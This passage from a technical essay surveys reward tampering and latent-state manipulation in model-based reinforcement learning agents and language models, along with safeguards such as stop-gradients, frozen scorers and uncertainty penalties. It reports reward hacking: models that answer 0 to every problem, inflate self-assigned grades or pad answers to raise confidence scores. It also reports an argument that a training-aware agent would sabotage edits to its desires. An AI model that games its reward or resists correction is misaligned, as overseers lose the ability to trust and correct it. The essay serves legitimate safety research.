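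The correspondence can also break when an agent improves its model. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so its goal no longer has a definite meaning. Defining the goal in terms of observations would avoid the crisis, because observations stay the same when the model changes. But de Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and an agent may try to manipulate a signal that only represents it.

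He proposes a way to translate a goal between two models with a finite number of hidden states. A function φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and a second function maps back. A program adjusts both functions until each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utility function U over the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns to them.

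In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the two corridors and mapped the middle cell of the new corridor almost equally to the two inner cells of the old one. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

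This method could correct the switch from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), because it compares how states behave and ignores the order in which a model lists them, but only if clean and dirty rooms behave differently in both models. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. A latent state with only 30 yes-or-no entries has about a billion possible values, so a table relating two such models would need about 10¹⁸ numbers. Joint training would require a new translation after every update.

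### Whether trained agents would want to tamper

These arguments describe what an agent would gain by tampering, but researchers disagree about whether training produces agents that pursue such gains. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it generally does not. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses the reward over completing the task when it can have only one. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza to get the reward.

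Turner views reward as a signal that shapes a network during training, and holds that the resulting network need not pursue that signal. Suppose a robot learns by trial and error and never covers its lens. Each reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, such as steering towards dirt. Covering the lens would have earned more reward, but the robot never tried it, so no update made it more likely. The trained robot may keep steering towards dirt even if someone shows it tape that it could use to cover the lens.

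In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy from its results without using a world model. DreamerV3's actor instead learns from actions simulated in its world model. If a cloth once fell over the lens and rewards followed, the model may predict the same rewards for covering the lens on purpose. The actor could then learn to cover it before the robot has tried doing so.

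Steven Byrnes reaches a conclusion similar to Turner's for agents that do plan with a model. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* considers an agent that cannot evaluate the true reward function on hypothetical situations. The agent must learn from experience which parts of its world model predict reward, and it plans using these learned preferences. It may come to want food or friendship, but it will want the reward signal itself only if training attaches value to that concept.

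He gives two reasons why this might not happen. Training may give credit to whatever the agent was considering just before an unexpected reward, and the signal itself comes too late to get that credit. Also, the first concept that predicts a reward tends to keep the credit. Suppose a child learns that sweets bring a reward of 1. At first the child predicts 0, and the prediction error of 1 makes sweets more desirable. Once the prediction reaches 1, the error is 0. If the child later learns that certain signals in the brain accompany the sweets, there is no error left to make those signals desirable.

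Byrnes does not rule out wireheading. He expects an agent could acquire a weak desire for reward that competes with its other desires, and he considers this more likely than an agent that wants only reward. He also warns that an agent aware of its own training would by default try to sabotage the process that edits its desires, since the edits could stop it from getting what it now wants. This motive is much the same as the one in Claim 8, and it does not require the agent to care about reward.

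Others have defended the older view. A commenter on Byrnes's essay agrees that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce agents that plan to maximise future reward, but points out that the analysis can still apply to planning agents designed to do so. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected more broadly to Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

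Byrnes's argument gives the least protection when rewards are computed from beliefs, because he assumes that the agent cannot query the true reward function. If the reward is a known function of the belief state, a planner can apply it to any belief state it imagines, as the agent in Claim 9 does. Such an agent pursues the reward by design. An accurate model keeps it from covering its lens with a photograph, because the model predicts that doing so will leave b unchanged.

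The dispute is also only about what agents would choose to do. In the example with the parameter w, the optimiser raised b without any action by the robot. A robot that does not seek reward could therefore still have an inflated belief that the room is clean, and so might stop cleaning.

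## Experiments with rewards read from the agent's own internal state

Several groups have trained agents whose only reward was a function of their own latent state or confidence. Some of these agents learned useful behaviour, while others learned to give the same answer to every question.

### Rewarding a stable latent state

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained agents to control moving objects without any external reward. Their method, IC2 (Intrinsic Control via Information Capture), learns a world model from camera images, with latent states like those of DreamerV2. At each step t, the model produces a belief qₜ(z), a probability distribution over latent states z. The latent visitation, q̄(z), is the average of these beliefs over the episode so far.

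The agent's objective is to keep the entropy of the distribution of latent states it visits low. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 if one latent state is certain and 1 bit if two are equally likely.

Rhinehart and colleagues compared several rewards built from these distributions, including the following, where E is the average over latent states drawn from qₜ:

- certainty, E[log qₜ(z)], which is high when the agent is sure of the current latent state;
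- niche creation, E[log q̄(z)], which is high when the current belief matches the latent states visited so far;
- the IC2 reward, E[log q̄(z) − log qₜ(z)], which is niche creation minus certainty.

Suppose a ball rolls back and forth between the left and right halves of a room, and the agent can stop it. The table gives the average of each quantity in bits, with visitation measured over a whole episode.

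| What the agent does | Its beliefs | Visitation entropy | Certainty | Niche creation | IC2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never looks | 50/50 at every step | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| watches the ball | certain, alternating between left and right | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| stops the ball | certain, always left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only niche creation gives a higher reward for stopping the ball than for both alternatives. The IC2 reward is just as high for an agent that never looks, because a belief that never changes always matches its own average. Rhinehart and colleagues subtract certainty to favour broader beliefs and so encourage exploration.

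The rewards were tested in a grid with two rooms, one empty and one containing moving particles that the agent can stop if they are in view. They were also tested in a Doom scenario in which the agent turns on the spot and shoots approaching monsters.

| Reward or policy | Particles stopped | Particles stopped, larger grid | Monsters shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 10.0 |
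| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 7.2 |
| Unsurprising images (earlier method) | 25% | 11% | 7.6 |
| Random actions | 61% | 27% | 14.2 |
| Expert with extra information | 98% | 89% | 28.0 |

The IC2 agent nearly matched the expert in the small grid and in Doom, so a reward on the latent state can teach an agent to control its environment. But small changes to the reward formula produced agents that did worse than random.

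### The dull corner and the uninformative encoder

An agent rewarded for predictable observations can earn that reward by going where nothing happens. The agent rewarded for unsurprising images often stayed in the empty room. In principle, a reward on the latent state avoids this, because an accurate model still represents the particles moving in the next room.

The agent rewarded for certainty had only 1 per cent of the particles in view on average, compared with 28 per cent for random actions. With an accurate model, staying away from the particles should have left it unsure where they were and lowered its reward. Its model may have been overconfident about the room it could not see, in which case the agent was manipulating its latent state. Alternatively, training may have failed to find a better policy. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

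In Doom, the niche-creation agent shot the monsters it could see at the start, then turned left and right over the area it had just cleared, where little happened.

The agent can also score well by standing still if the model's latent state does not represent moving objects. Rhinehart and colleagues trained the model to reconstruct images, which penalises an encoder that leaves the particles out. They also trained a separate exploration policy to find situations where several versions of the dynamics model made different predictions, and used the data it collected to train the world model.

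Neither policy's loss could change the world model, so the encoder had no direct incentive to make the reward easier to earn. Rhinehart and colleagues chose this separation to simplify the implementation, not as a safeguard. Their results do not show what the encoder would have learned without the separation.

### Confidence as a reward for language models

In the language-model experiments below, each episode is a single response to a prompt. The same network often produces both the response and its score, so each update to the policy also changes the scorer. Most of the tasks have known answers, so researchers can compare the score with real accuracy. These models are not world-model agents in the strict sense, because they do not predict how an environment will respond to their actions or plan through imagined latent states.

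Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used the model's confidence as its reward. For an answer of n tokens (words or parts of words) and a vocabulary of V possible tokens, self-certainty is

C = −(1 / nV) Σ log(V · p),

where p is the predicted probability of a token and the sum covers every vocabulary entry at every position. With a vocabulary of two tokens, predictions of 0.5 and 0.5 give a self-certainty of 0, predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and predictions of 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

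The model wrote seven answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. Training made the more confident answers more likely, using the same kind of advantage as Zhu and colleagues' robot training. The table shows how Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, performed afterwards.

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
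| none | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| correct answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |

Accuracy rose along with confidence. Some of the gains came from learning to follow instructions. A smaller model, for example, improved from 9 to 53 per cent on MATH500, but it had begun by answering chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. A random reward made Qwen2.5-3B much worse, so its improvement did not come from training on just any signal.

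Other measures of confidence were less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded low entropy in the next-token predictions, the smaller model ended up printing the same character whatever the prompt. When they rewarded the total log-probability of an answer, the answers became very short, because every extra token lowers the total. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens encouraged overly long answers.

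How the optimiser uses the score also matters. In the successful runs, self-certainty only determined how strongly to reinforce each sampled answer. Zhao and colleagues also tried using the gradient of self-certainty itself, so that every update changed the network in the direction that raised its confidence fastest. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

### Majority vote and the answer zero

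A developer can also reward agreement between a model's answers instead of confidence. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

A majority-vote reward can help because the most common answer is often right. Suppose a model gives one answer to each question 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time. The more common answer is right for 70 questions in 100, and the less common answer is right for the other 30. The model's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 per cent. If training makes it always give the more common answer, its accuracy rises to 70 per cent, but it gets the other 30 questions wrong every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote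 reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

On two of three training sets, Shafayat and colleagues' model roughly matched the peak accuracy of one trained on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose at the same rate at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. As accuracy collapsed, the model's reward jumped, and its outputs became nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

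A model that always gives the same answer receives the maximum reward, because all 32 answers agree. It can do this without losing its mathematical knowledge. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. It does the same on a physics problem, and both responses receive the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports correct reasoning followed by a final answer of 0.

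Shafayat and colleagues found ways to avoid or delay the collapse. A labelled sample of 1 per cent of the problems was enough to show when to stop training. When they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, which they could select by how often the model's answers agreed, accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data.

The model did not collapse when trained on a test set of only 30 problems. Once it settled on one answer to each problem, all 32 of its attempts at a problem earned the same reward and the updates stopped. On a large training set, new problems kept providing updates that favoured agreement.

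He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared rewards based on confidence with rewards based on agreement. They concluded that all of these rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences, and that accuracy consistently rises and then falls. The timing of the fall depends mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matches correctness, not on the details of the method. They too found that small training sets prevent collapse, even when all of the model's initial preferences are wrong.

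This suggests that Zhao and colleagues' stable results might not last through longer training. In one comparison, their method kept its accuracy for two passes through the problems, but two passes are only about 117 updates at their usual batch size. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still calls it an open question when training without labels works.

### Grades written by the model

In Africa and Ting's experiment with self-graded summaries, described earlier, the reward rose almost to its maximum while accuracy stayed low. The model wrote its grade after its answer, so it could raise the grade without changing the answer. Once nearly every grade is 1, most answers earn almost the same reward, so training gets little signal about which summaries are better.

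Under the self-grading reward, the model inflated its grades much less when classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with grades only about 0.20 above accuracy. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage manipulation more because honest work brings a less certain reward. They did not test a frozen copy of the model as the grader.

### What freezing the scorer changes

Two of the language-model experiments compared a frozen scorer with one that changed along with the policy, and they produced opposite results.

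Zhao and colleagues scored responses for self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so adding text that is easy for the scorer to predict can raise it. If 200 tokens of real work average 10 and 200 added tokens average 20, the score rises from 10 to 15. When the researchers instead updated the scorer along with the policy, training remained stable.

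Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse by freezing the source of the reward. They used the original model's majority answers, computed once before training, as fixed labels. Accuracy remained stable and was comparable to the best results with continuously updated votes.

The difference probably arises because only Zhao and colleagues' policy could cause new errors in its reward. Their frozen model scored each new answer, so the policy could learn to write text that the model scored too highly. Shafayat and colleagues' labels were already fixed, so a policy that always answered 0 would earn a reward only on problems where the original model's majority answer had been 0. The policy could still learn wrong answers from incorrect labels.

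Updating the scorer is not a reliable safeguard either. Zhao and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter model trained with their original settings collapsed at the start of training, even though the scorer was updated along with the model. Even before training, the model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training strengthened this behavior. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more answers per problem restored stable training.

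### Rewards from features inside a frozen model

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a model's internal activations to reduce false claims. They trained probes, small networks that read another network's activations, on a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT, a language model with 12 billion parameters. A larger model with web search provided the labels for the probes.

When a probe flags a claim as probably false, the policy chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes estimate whether a retraction or correction resolves the error, and their estimate becomes part of the reward. The reward also includes the original model's ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic.

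The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer false claims. Of those 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the trained policy making fewer false claims in the first place, while 35 came from placing corrections in the text as the model was still writing and 13 from the corrections themselves. These results used the best of 32 candidate corrections, so they do not measure the effect of training alone.

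During training, the probes read the frozen model's activations, not those of the policy being trained. The policy could therefore influence the reward through the text it wrote, but not by changing its internal representation. The experiment does not show what would have happened if the probes had read the changing network. The probes, unlike self-certainty, had learned from outside judgements of the facts, which may have made them harder to exploit.

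Training against a detector of unwanted behaviour can have a similar problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy and its evaluator often adapt to each other and come to share blind spots.

### Which findings apply to latent world models

Following the gradient of an internal score is dangerous even when no language is involved, as the earlier example with the parameter w showed. Using the score only to weight sampled actions, with a stop-gradient before the encoder, keeps the reward's gradient from changing the encoder, but the policy can still learn to reach situations that the encoder represents incorrectly.

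A latent reward can also have a trivial maximum, like the answer 0. For example, an encoder that produces the same latent state for every image would maximize a reward for certainty or stability. World models usually must also predict images, which is a safeguard the language models lacked. But if the reward depends on only one entry of the latent state, that entry could stay constant while the others carry the information needed to predict the images.

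Freezing an encoder is more like freezing Zhao and colleagues' scorer than like fixing labels in advance, because the policy still affects which images the encoder receives and can search for ones that earn too much reward. Fixed labels are harder to use for a robot because its actions change the room. For example, if the floor was labelled clean this morning, that label is out of date once the robot tips out its dustbin.

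The early gains in accuracy depend more on language, because training on large amounts of human text had already given the models many correct answers. Reinforcing their preferences therefore often helped. An agent that learns its world model from scratch lacks this advantage, and its first confident beliefs may be wrong. The particular tricks also depend on the format. For example, a robot has no final-answer box, so it can't write 0 in one.

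The language models answered problems from a fixed training set, so a wrong answer did not affect which problem came next, whereas a robot can avoid the data that would correct it.

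## Separating and constraining the learned dynamics

Developers protect a world model partly by keeping reward out of its training and partly by limiting how much a policy can rely on its predictions. The Dreamer agents have kept world-model training separate from policy training since 2019. Most of the limits on how policies use a model's predictions come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data.

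### What a stop-gradient blocks

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes the first Dreamer agent, whose world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn from imagined rollouts. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* says that DreamerV2 also keeps the model fixed during this stage, "so the actor and value gradients do not affect its representations". The stated reason concerns the latent states in general, but fixing the model also prevents these gradients from making it optimistic.

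The wine stain shows what the barrier does. Let p be the probability that the policy vacuums and m the model's probability that vacuuming removes the stain. Vacuuming earns 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and scrubbing earns 8. The imagined return is

J = 10pm + 8(1 − p).

The gradient of J is 10p with respect to m, and 10m − 8 with respect to p. If training adjusts both numbers to raise J, m goes up whenever the robot vacuums at all, although vacuuming never removes the real stain. A stop-gradient keeps the value of m in the formula but treats its gradient as zero, so only the prediction loss can change m. It leaves the gradient for p unchanged, so the policy can still exploit errors that the data have left in the model. If poor data have left m at 0.9, the gradient for p is +1 and the policy learns to vacuum. At m = 0.5, the gradient is −3 and the policy learns to scrub.

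The first Dreamer's actor could find such errors more easily because its gradients passed through the model's calculations, without changing the model's weights. Each update therefore used the exact effect of a small change in the action on the predicted return. If the model wrongly predicts that a faster brush always removes more dirt, every update pushes the actor towards faster brushing. DreamerV3's actor only reinforces sampled actions that turned out well in imagination, which is a less precise signal but still favours actions that exploit an error.

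Stricter separation appears to reduce performance only slightly. In DreamerV2, the loss for predicting rewards normally helps shape the latent state. Blocking its gradient lowered the average score over 55 Atari games from 0.25 to 0.24, with each score capped at the human world record of 1. The agent did better in 15 games, worse in 22 and about the same in 18. Another average, which a few games dominate, fell by almost half. Blocking the gradient from image reconstruction lowered the capped score to 0.01. An encoder can therefore support good play without learning from rewards, although these scores don't show whether the separation prevented any manipulation.

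### Freezing the model and the scorer

Even with separate losses, the policy influences the model by collecting the data the model trains on. Freezing the model while the policy trains removes this influence. The freeze has to include the encoder as well as the reward predictor, because an encoder update can change what the predictor's inputs mean.

A frozen model also has fixed errors, which the policy has plenty of time to find. The frozen scorer in Zhao and colleagues' language-model experiment failed in this way. Dreamer 4 reduces the risk by penalising its policy for departing from a frozen copy that had learned to imitate human players. This is meant to keep the policy within what Hafner and colleagues call "the space of reasonable behaviors". The penalty is 0.3 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is larger for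 actions that the copy rarely chose, for which the recordings contain few examples. If the policy starts always choosing one action, the penalty is 0.3 × ln 2 ≈ 0.2 if the copy chose that action half the time, and 0.3 × ln 1,000 ≈ 2.1 if the copy chose it once in 1,000 times.

Dreamer 4's policy update also uses only the sign of the advantage, so a rollout that beats the critic's estimate by 100 counts no more than one that beats it by 0.1. This reduces the damage from a single wildly wrong prediction, but many small false gains still add up. The Minecraft results come from the complete agent, so they don't show how much either measure contributed.

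Slow updates are a compromise between freezing and continuous training. DreamerV2 trains its critic towards targets from a copy of the critic, which it refreshes every 100 updates. DreamerV3 instead pulls the critic towards the predictions of a copy whose weights are a moving average of the critic's own (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). Both methods stabilise the critic, which learns partly from its own estimates. But slow copies eventually follow any lasting drift. A copy that moves 1 per cent of the way towards the current network at each update covers 63 per cent of a permanent shift in 100 updates.

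Jiang and colleagues combined freezing with correction by retraining their fixed video model once the policy had improved.

### Tying latent states to observations

Reconstruction penalises an encoder that gives every image the same vector, because the decoder cannot draw different images from identical vectors.

*Dream to Control* also describes a contrastive loss, which needs no decoder. It rewards the encoder for producing a latent state s that identifies the image o it came from:

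ln q(s | o) − ln Σ q(s | o′), summed over all images o′ in the batch.

With four images in the batch, an encoder that treats them all alike scores −ln 4 ≈ −1.39, and one that separates them completely scores 0. But if the images show four rooms with different furniture, the encoder can score 0 by recording the furniture and ignoring the dirt. The loss therefore prevents total collapse but doesn't guarantee that the latent state keeps the information the reward depends on.

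Reconstruction has a related weakness, because it gives weight to whatever fills the image. DreamerV2 did poorly at Video Pinball, and its developers suspect this was because the ball occupies only one of the 4,096 pixels in each input image. In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber tested a more severe case by putting a simulated cheetah in front of a grid of 256 coloured squares, whose colours depended only on the time and the agent's last action. DreamerV3 learned to reproduce the squares accurately, but the cheetah became blurred or disappeared into the background in its reconstructions.

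Hutson and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to errors in objects that affect the policy's actions. A segmentation network divides the image into objects, and the gradient of the action with respect to the pixels measures how much each object affects the action. They report a twofold improvement in robustness to difficult distractions, though results varied considerably between runs.

This method gives the policy some influence over the model again. The loss still pulls each pixel towards the recorded image, so it does not favour optimistic predictions. But if the robot's policy ignores the floor under the table, the model will represent that floor less accurately. To limit this, the method spreads a tenth of the weight evenly over the image. Hutson and colleagues warn that without background weight of this kind, training can get stuck with both a bad policy and a bad model.

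No loss of this kind detects a photograph taped over the lens. The decoder can reconstruct the photograph perfectly.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

If the model will always have errors, the developer can lower the predicted reward wherever they are likely. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derived a penalty of this kind for offline learning. Their starting point is an exact expression for the gap between imagined and real return when both use the same reward function:

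imagined return − real return = γ Σ (V_model − V_real).

The sum runs over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, with later visits discounted. V_model is the average value of the next state if the model chooses it, and V_real is the average if reality does. Both averages use the policy's real value function. With rewards between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so the difference at one step is at most the model's error in probability times 1/(1 − γ). This gives the penalised reward

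r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a), with λ = γ/(1 − γ),

where u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error. If u is never smaller than the true error, the return computed from r̃ never exceeds the real return.

Suppose the robot has one chance to remove a stain. It earns 1 at every later step if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. At γ = 0.9, success is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and λ is also 9. Assume the model predicts everything after the attempt exactly.

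| | Vacuum | Brush |
|---|---|---|
| Real probability of success | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Predicted probability | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| True error | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Estimated error u | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Imagined return | 8.55 | 7.38 |
| Penalty (9u) | 3.60 | 0.45 |
| Penalised return | 4.95 | 6.93 |
| Real return | 5.40 | 7.20 |

The penalty makes the robot use the brush instead of vacuuming, and both penalised returns lie below the real ones. Yu and colleagues' theory also limits how much return this caution can lose. The chosen policy can fall short of any other policy by at most twice that other policy's total penalty, so the robot here is sure to earn at least 7.20 − 0.90 = 6.30.

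Long horizons make the theoretical penalty severe. At γ = 0.997, λ is about 332, so an estimated error of 0.003 cancels the highest possible reward for a step. A developer who chooses a smaller λ to avoid this loses the guarantee.

The unpenalised method that Yu and colleagues started from already did well on offline tasks, and they report that the penalty improved it substantially. They estimated u from the model's predicted variance. As *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes, this was one of several possible heuristics, and later researchers tried others in the same algorithm. Predicted variance can be high even where the model has plenty of data, because it also reflects real randomness, such as a brush that slips one time in five. Many later methods train several networks on the same recordings and measure how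 much their predictions differ, which is a more direct sign of missing data.

Newer work has changed the uncertainty estimator and the way the policy learns more than the penalty formula. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still gives r − λu as the generic form. For robots, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) penalises uncertainty due to missing data and uses an optimiser that limits how far the policy moves in each update. HaWMPO, another variant, discounts rewards from unreliable generated video.

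### Penalties in a latent space

Training several complete video models to measure their disagreement takes a lot of memory and computation. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020) therefore measured disagreement in the latent space. Their method, LOMPO, has one encoder, one decoder and several latent transition models. Each training step uses a randomly chosen transition model, so they all learn to predict in the same latent space with little extra memory or computation. The penalty grows as the transition models disagree more about the next latent state. The researchers report that LOMPO matched or outperformed earlier methods on four simulated tasks and on closing a drawer with a real robot.

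Sharing an encoder leaves the same gap as in ALM. If the encoder gives clean and dirty floors the same vector, the transition models' predictions from that vector agree, so the penalty disappears where the latent state has lost the information about dirt. Rafailov and colleagues prove their lower bound for an estimator that bounds the latent model's error, but acknowledge that in practice they have only heuristics.

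The penalty covers errors in the transitions, but not necessarily errors in the reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that MOPO's analysis assumes a known reward function. If the transition models correctly predict a faint stain but the reward predictor mistakes it for a clean floor, disagreement among the transition models won't reveal the mistake. The paper proves a guarantee for a related method that learns its rewards from the recordings, with an error that shrinks as the data grow. The guarantee helps with a badly fitted reward predictor, but not with recorded rewards that were already wrong.

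### Stopping before errors build up

The model can end a rollout when its predictions become unreliable, instead of reducing the reward. *MOReL* (Kidambi and Netrapalli, 2020) uses a pessimistic model in which entering an uncertain region sends the agent to a state it can never leave. In the stain example, a limit of u = 0.3 would end any rollout that uses the vacuum, for a return of 0. The brush would keep its imagined return of 7.38, slightly above its real 7.20, because errors below the limit carry no penalty. This fits the claim in *MOReL*'s abstract that the pessimistic return is only an approximate lower bound. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

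*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this rule, but its method ends rollouts in flagged regions with a reward of 0 from then on, whereas MOReL often adds a large negative reward. The difference matters if ordinary rewards are negative. At γ = 0.9, a robot that loses 1 for every step the floor stays dirty has a return of −10 if it never succeeds. Ending the rollout for 0 would give a higher return than that, so the policy would head for the regions where the model is least reliable.

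Limiting rollouts to a fixed length requires no estimate of uncertainty. MBPO (model-based policy optimization), the method that MOPO extends, starts each rollout from a recorded state and runs it for only k steps. Lobel and Parr's argument implies that a model with an error of 0.02 at each step still shares at least 90 per cent of its probability with reality after 5 steps, but guarantees only 36 per cent after 50. Starting again from a recorded state resets the step count. A short rollout does not protect against an error in its first step, such as a stain that vanishes at once, and the critic can carry errors beyond the final step. Raising the sampling temperature, as in the Doom experiment, is another crude limit that needs no error estimate.

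More accurate models have made longer rollouts practical. Li and colleagues, for example, trained walking robots on rollouts of 100 steps. Dreamer 4 reduces the build-up of errors by predicting clean frame representations directly and by adding a little noise to past frames, so that the model learns to tolerate flaws in its own output. In a test, a human player attempted 16 Minecraft tasks, such as building a wall, inside each of two models. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to generate large structures that the player hadn't built. A policy trained in such a model could earn rewards for these structures without learning to build them.

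### Training the model against the policy

A model can also take the opposite side from the policy. Among all the models that fit the recordings well enough, training looks for the one in which the current policy does worst, and the policy then tries to do well even there:

maximise over policies π: the lowest J(π, q) over all plausible models q.

Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier methods more often trained the model to oppose the policy than to cooperate with it. RAMBO (robust adversarial model-based offline reinforcement learning) takes the adversarial approach.

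Adversarial training is more pessimistic about the vacuum than the brush, because the robot has tried the vacuum only twice, with 1 success, and the brush 100 times, with 60. If a model counts as plausible when it lowers the total log-probability of these results by no more than 2, the brush's success rate can fall from 60 to about 50 per cent, while the vacuum's can fall from 50 to about 4 per cent. Reward-biased estimation was optimistic about the vacuum for the same reason. Under adversarial training, the robot chooses the brush and avoids being misled by a lucky attempt, but if the vacuum's real success rate is 70 per cent, the robot never discovers that the vacuum is better.

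Unlike a stop-gradient, this method lets the return change the model's parameters. The changes lower the policy's score, so they cannot produce the inflation that single-objective training allows. The protection depends on the set of plausible models. If the set is too small, it may contain no model in which the exploited error disappears, and if it is too large, the policy may avoid every useful action.

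### Optimism about reward and pessimism about harm

An agent that can still collect data has a reason to be optimistic about reward, because it will discover some of its mistakes, but a robot may do damage while discovering them. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, therefore treated the two quantities differently. Their agent, LAMBDA, receives a cost signal for unsafe events as well as a reward. It solves

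maximise the highest plausible J(π, q), while keeping the highest plausible cost at or below a limit d.

LAMBDA estimates both maxima by sampling several world models that fit its data and running the policy in each. Suppose five models predict total costs of 12, 18, 20, 22 and 31 for a route between two vases, and the limit is 25. The average, 20.6, is within the limit, but LAMBDA uses the highest estimate, 31, so training pushes the policy away from that route. LAMBDA also uses the highest of the five reward estimates, which encourages the robot to try routes whose benefits are uncertain.

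On six simulated navigation tasks with camera images, LAMBDA was the only method tested that kept its costs within the limit on every task. A version that used the average of the sampled models was less safe and earned less reward. LAMBDA failed to learn one task, pushing a box to a goal, and As and colleagues attribute this failure to how little the robot could see. The limit applied to the finished policies, while during training LAMBDA incurred costs similar to those of the best earlier method.

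LAMBDA protects against latent-state manipulation only where the resulting harm is one that the designer has included in the cost. It deliberately uses the highest of several reward estimates, so a policy can exploit that estimate until real data correct the models. LAMBDA also assumes that the true dynamics are among the plausible models, and if none of its five models represents the vase, the highest predicted cost is zero.

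### When the model is confidently wrong

The uncertainty estimate comes from the same kind of network, and usually the same data, as the prediction it is supposed to check. In the stain example, suppose the networks' predictions about the vacuum are too similar, so u is 0.03 instead of 0.40. The penalty falls to 0.27, and the penalised return rises to 8.28, above the brush's 6.93. The robot vacuums and earns 5.40, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

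Training makes such cases more likely to matter. Maximising r − λu steers a policy towards situations with a high predicted reward and a low estimated error, including those where the estimate has missed an error. If a model overestimates the reward in 1,000 situations and the estimate catches 99 per cent of them, ten remain, and a policy has to find only one to exploit the model. Accuracy on a typical recording is therefore weak evidence of how well the penalty will work under optimisation.

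A penalty based on an imperfect estimate can still be useful if it lowers the scores of enough bad policies for a better one to score highest. MOPO's improvement over the same method without a penalty supports this. But this argument defends only average performance, and it gives up the lower bound that would have ruled out a confident error.

Using more varied networks can help if they make different mistakes. If each of five networks independently had a 10 per cent chance of making the same error, all five would make it once in 100,000 cases. When the networks share data and an encoder, their mistakes are not independent, and in the worst case all five fail together 10 per cent of the time. Another option, used in HaWMPO, is to train a separate network on comparisons of generated and recorded video. This adds some outside evidence, but that network can also fail on unfamiliar clips.

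Dreamer 4's penalty for unusual actions does not require estimating error, because the developer can calculate exactly how far the policy has moved from its frozen copy. However, the penalty may keep the policy too close to the recorded behaviour, and a familiar action can still lead to a badly predicted result. The log(p/q) correction in *Mismatched No More* does not solve this problem, because its classifier can also give wrong answers with high confidence.

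New observations provide the most independent check on the model. If a stain remains after vacuuming, the prediction that it would be gone was wrong, however closely the networks agreed. New observations are not enough if the reward itself is wrong or a photograph covers the camera lens, so in those cases someone has to inspect the floor.

The table compares the safeguards by the four routes to a false score.

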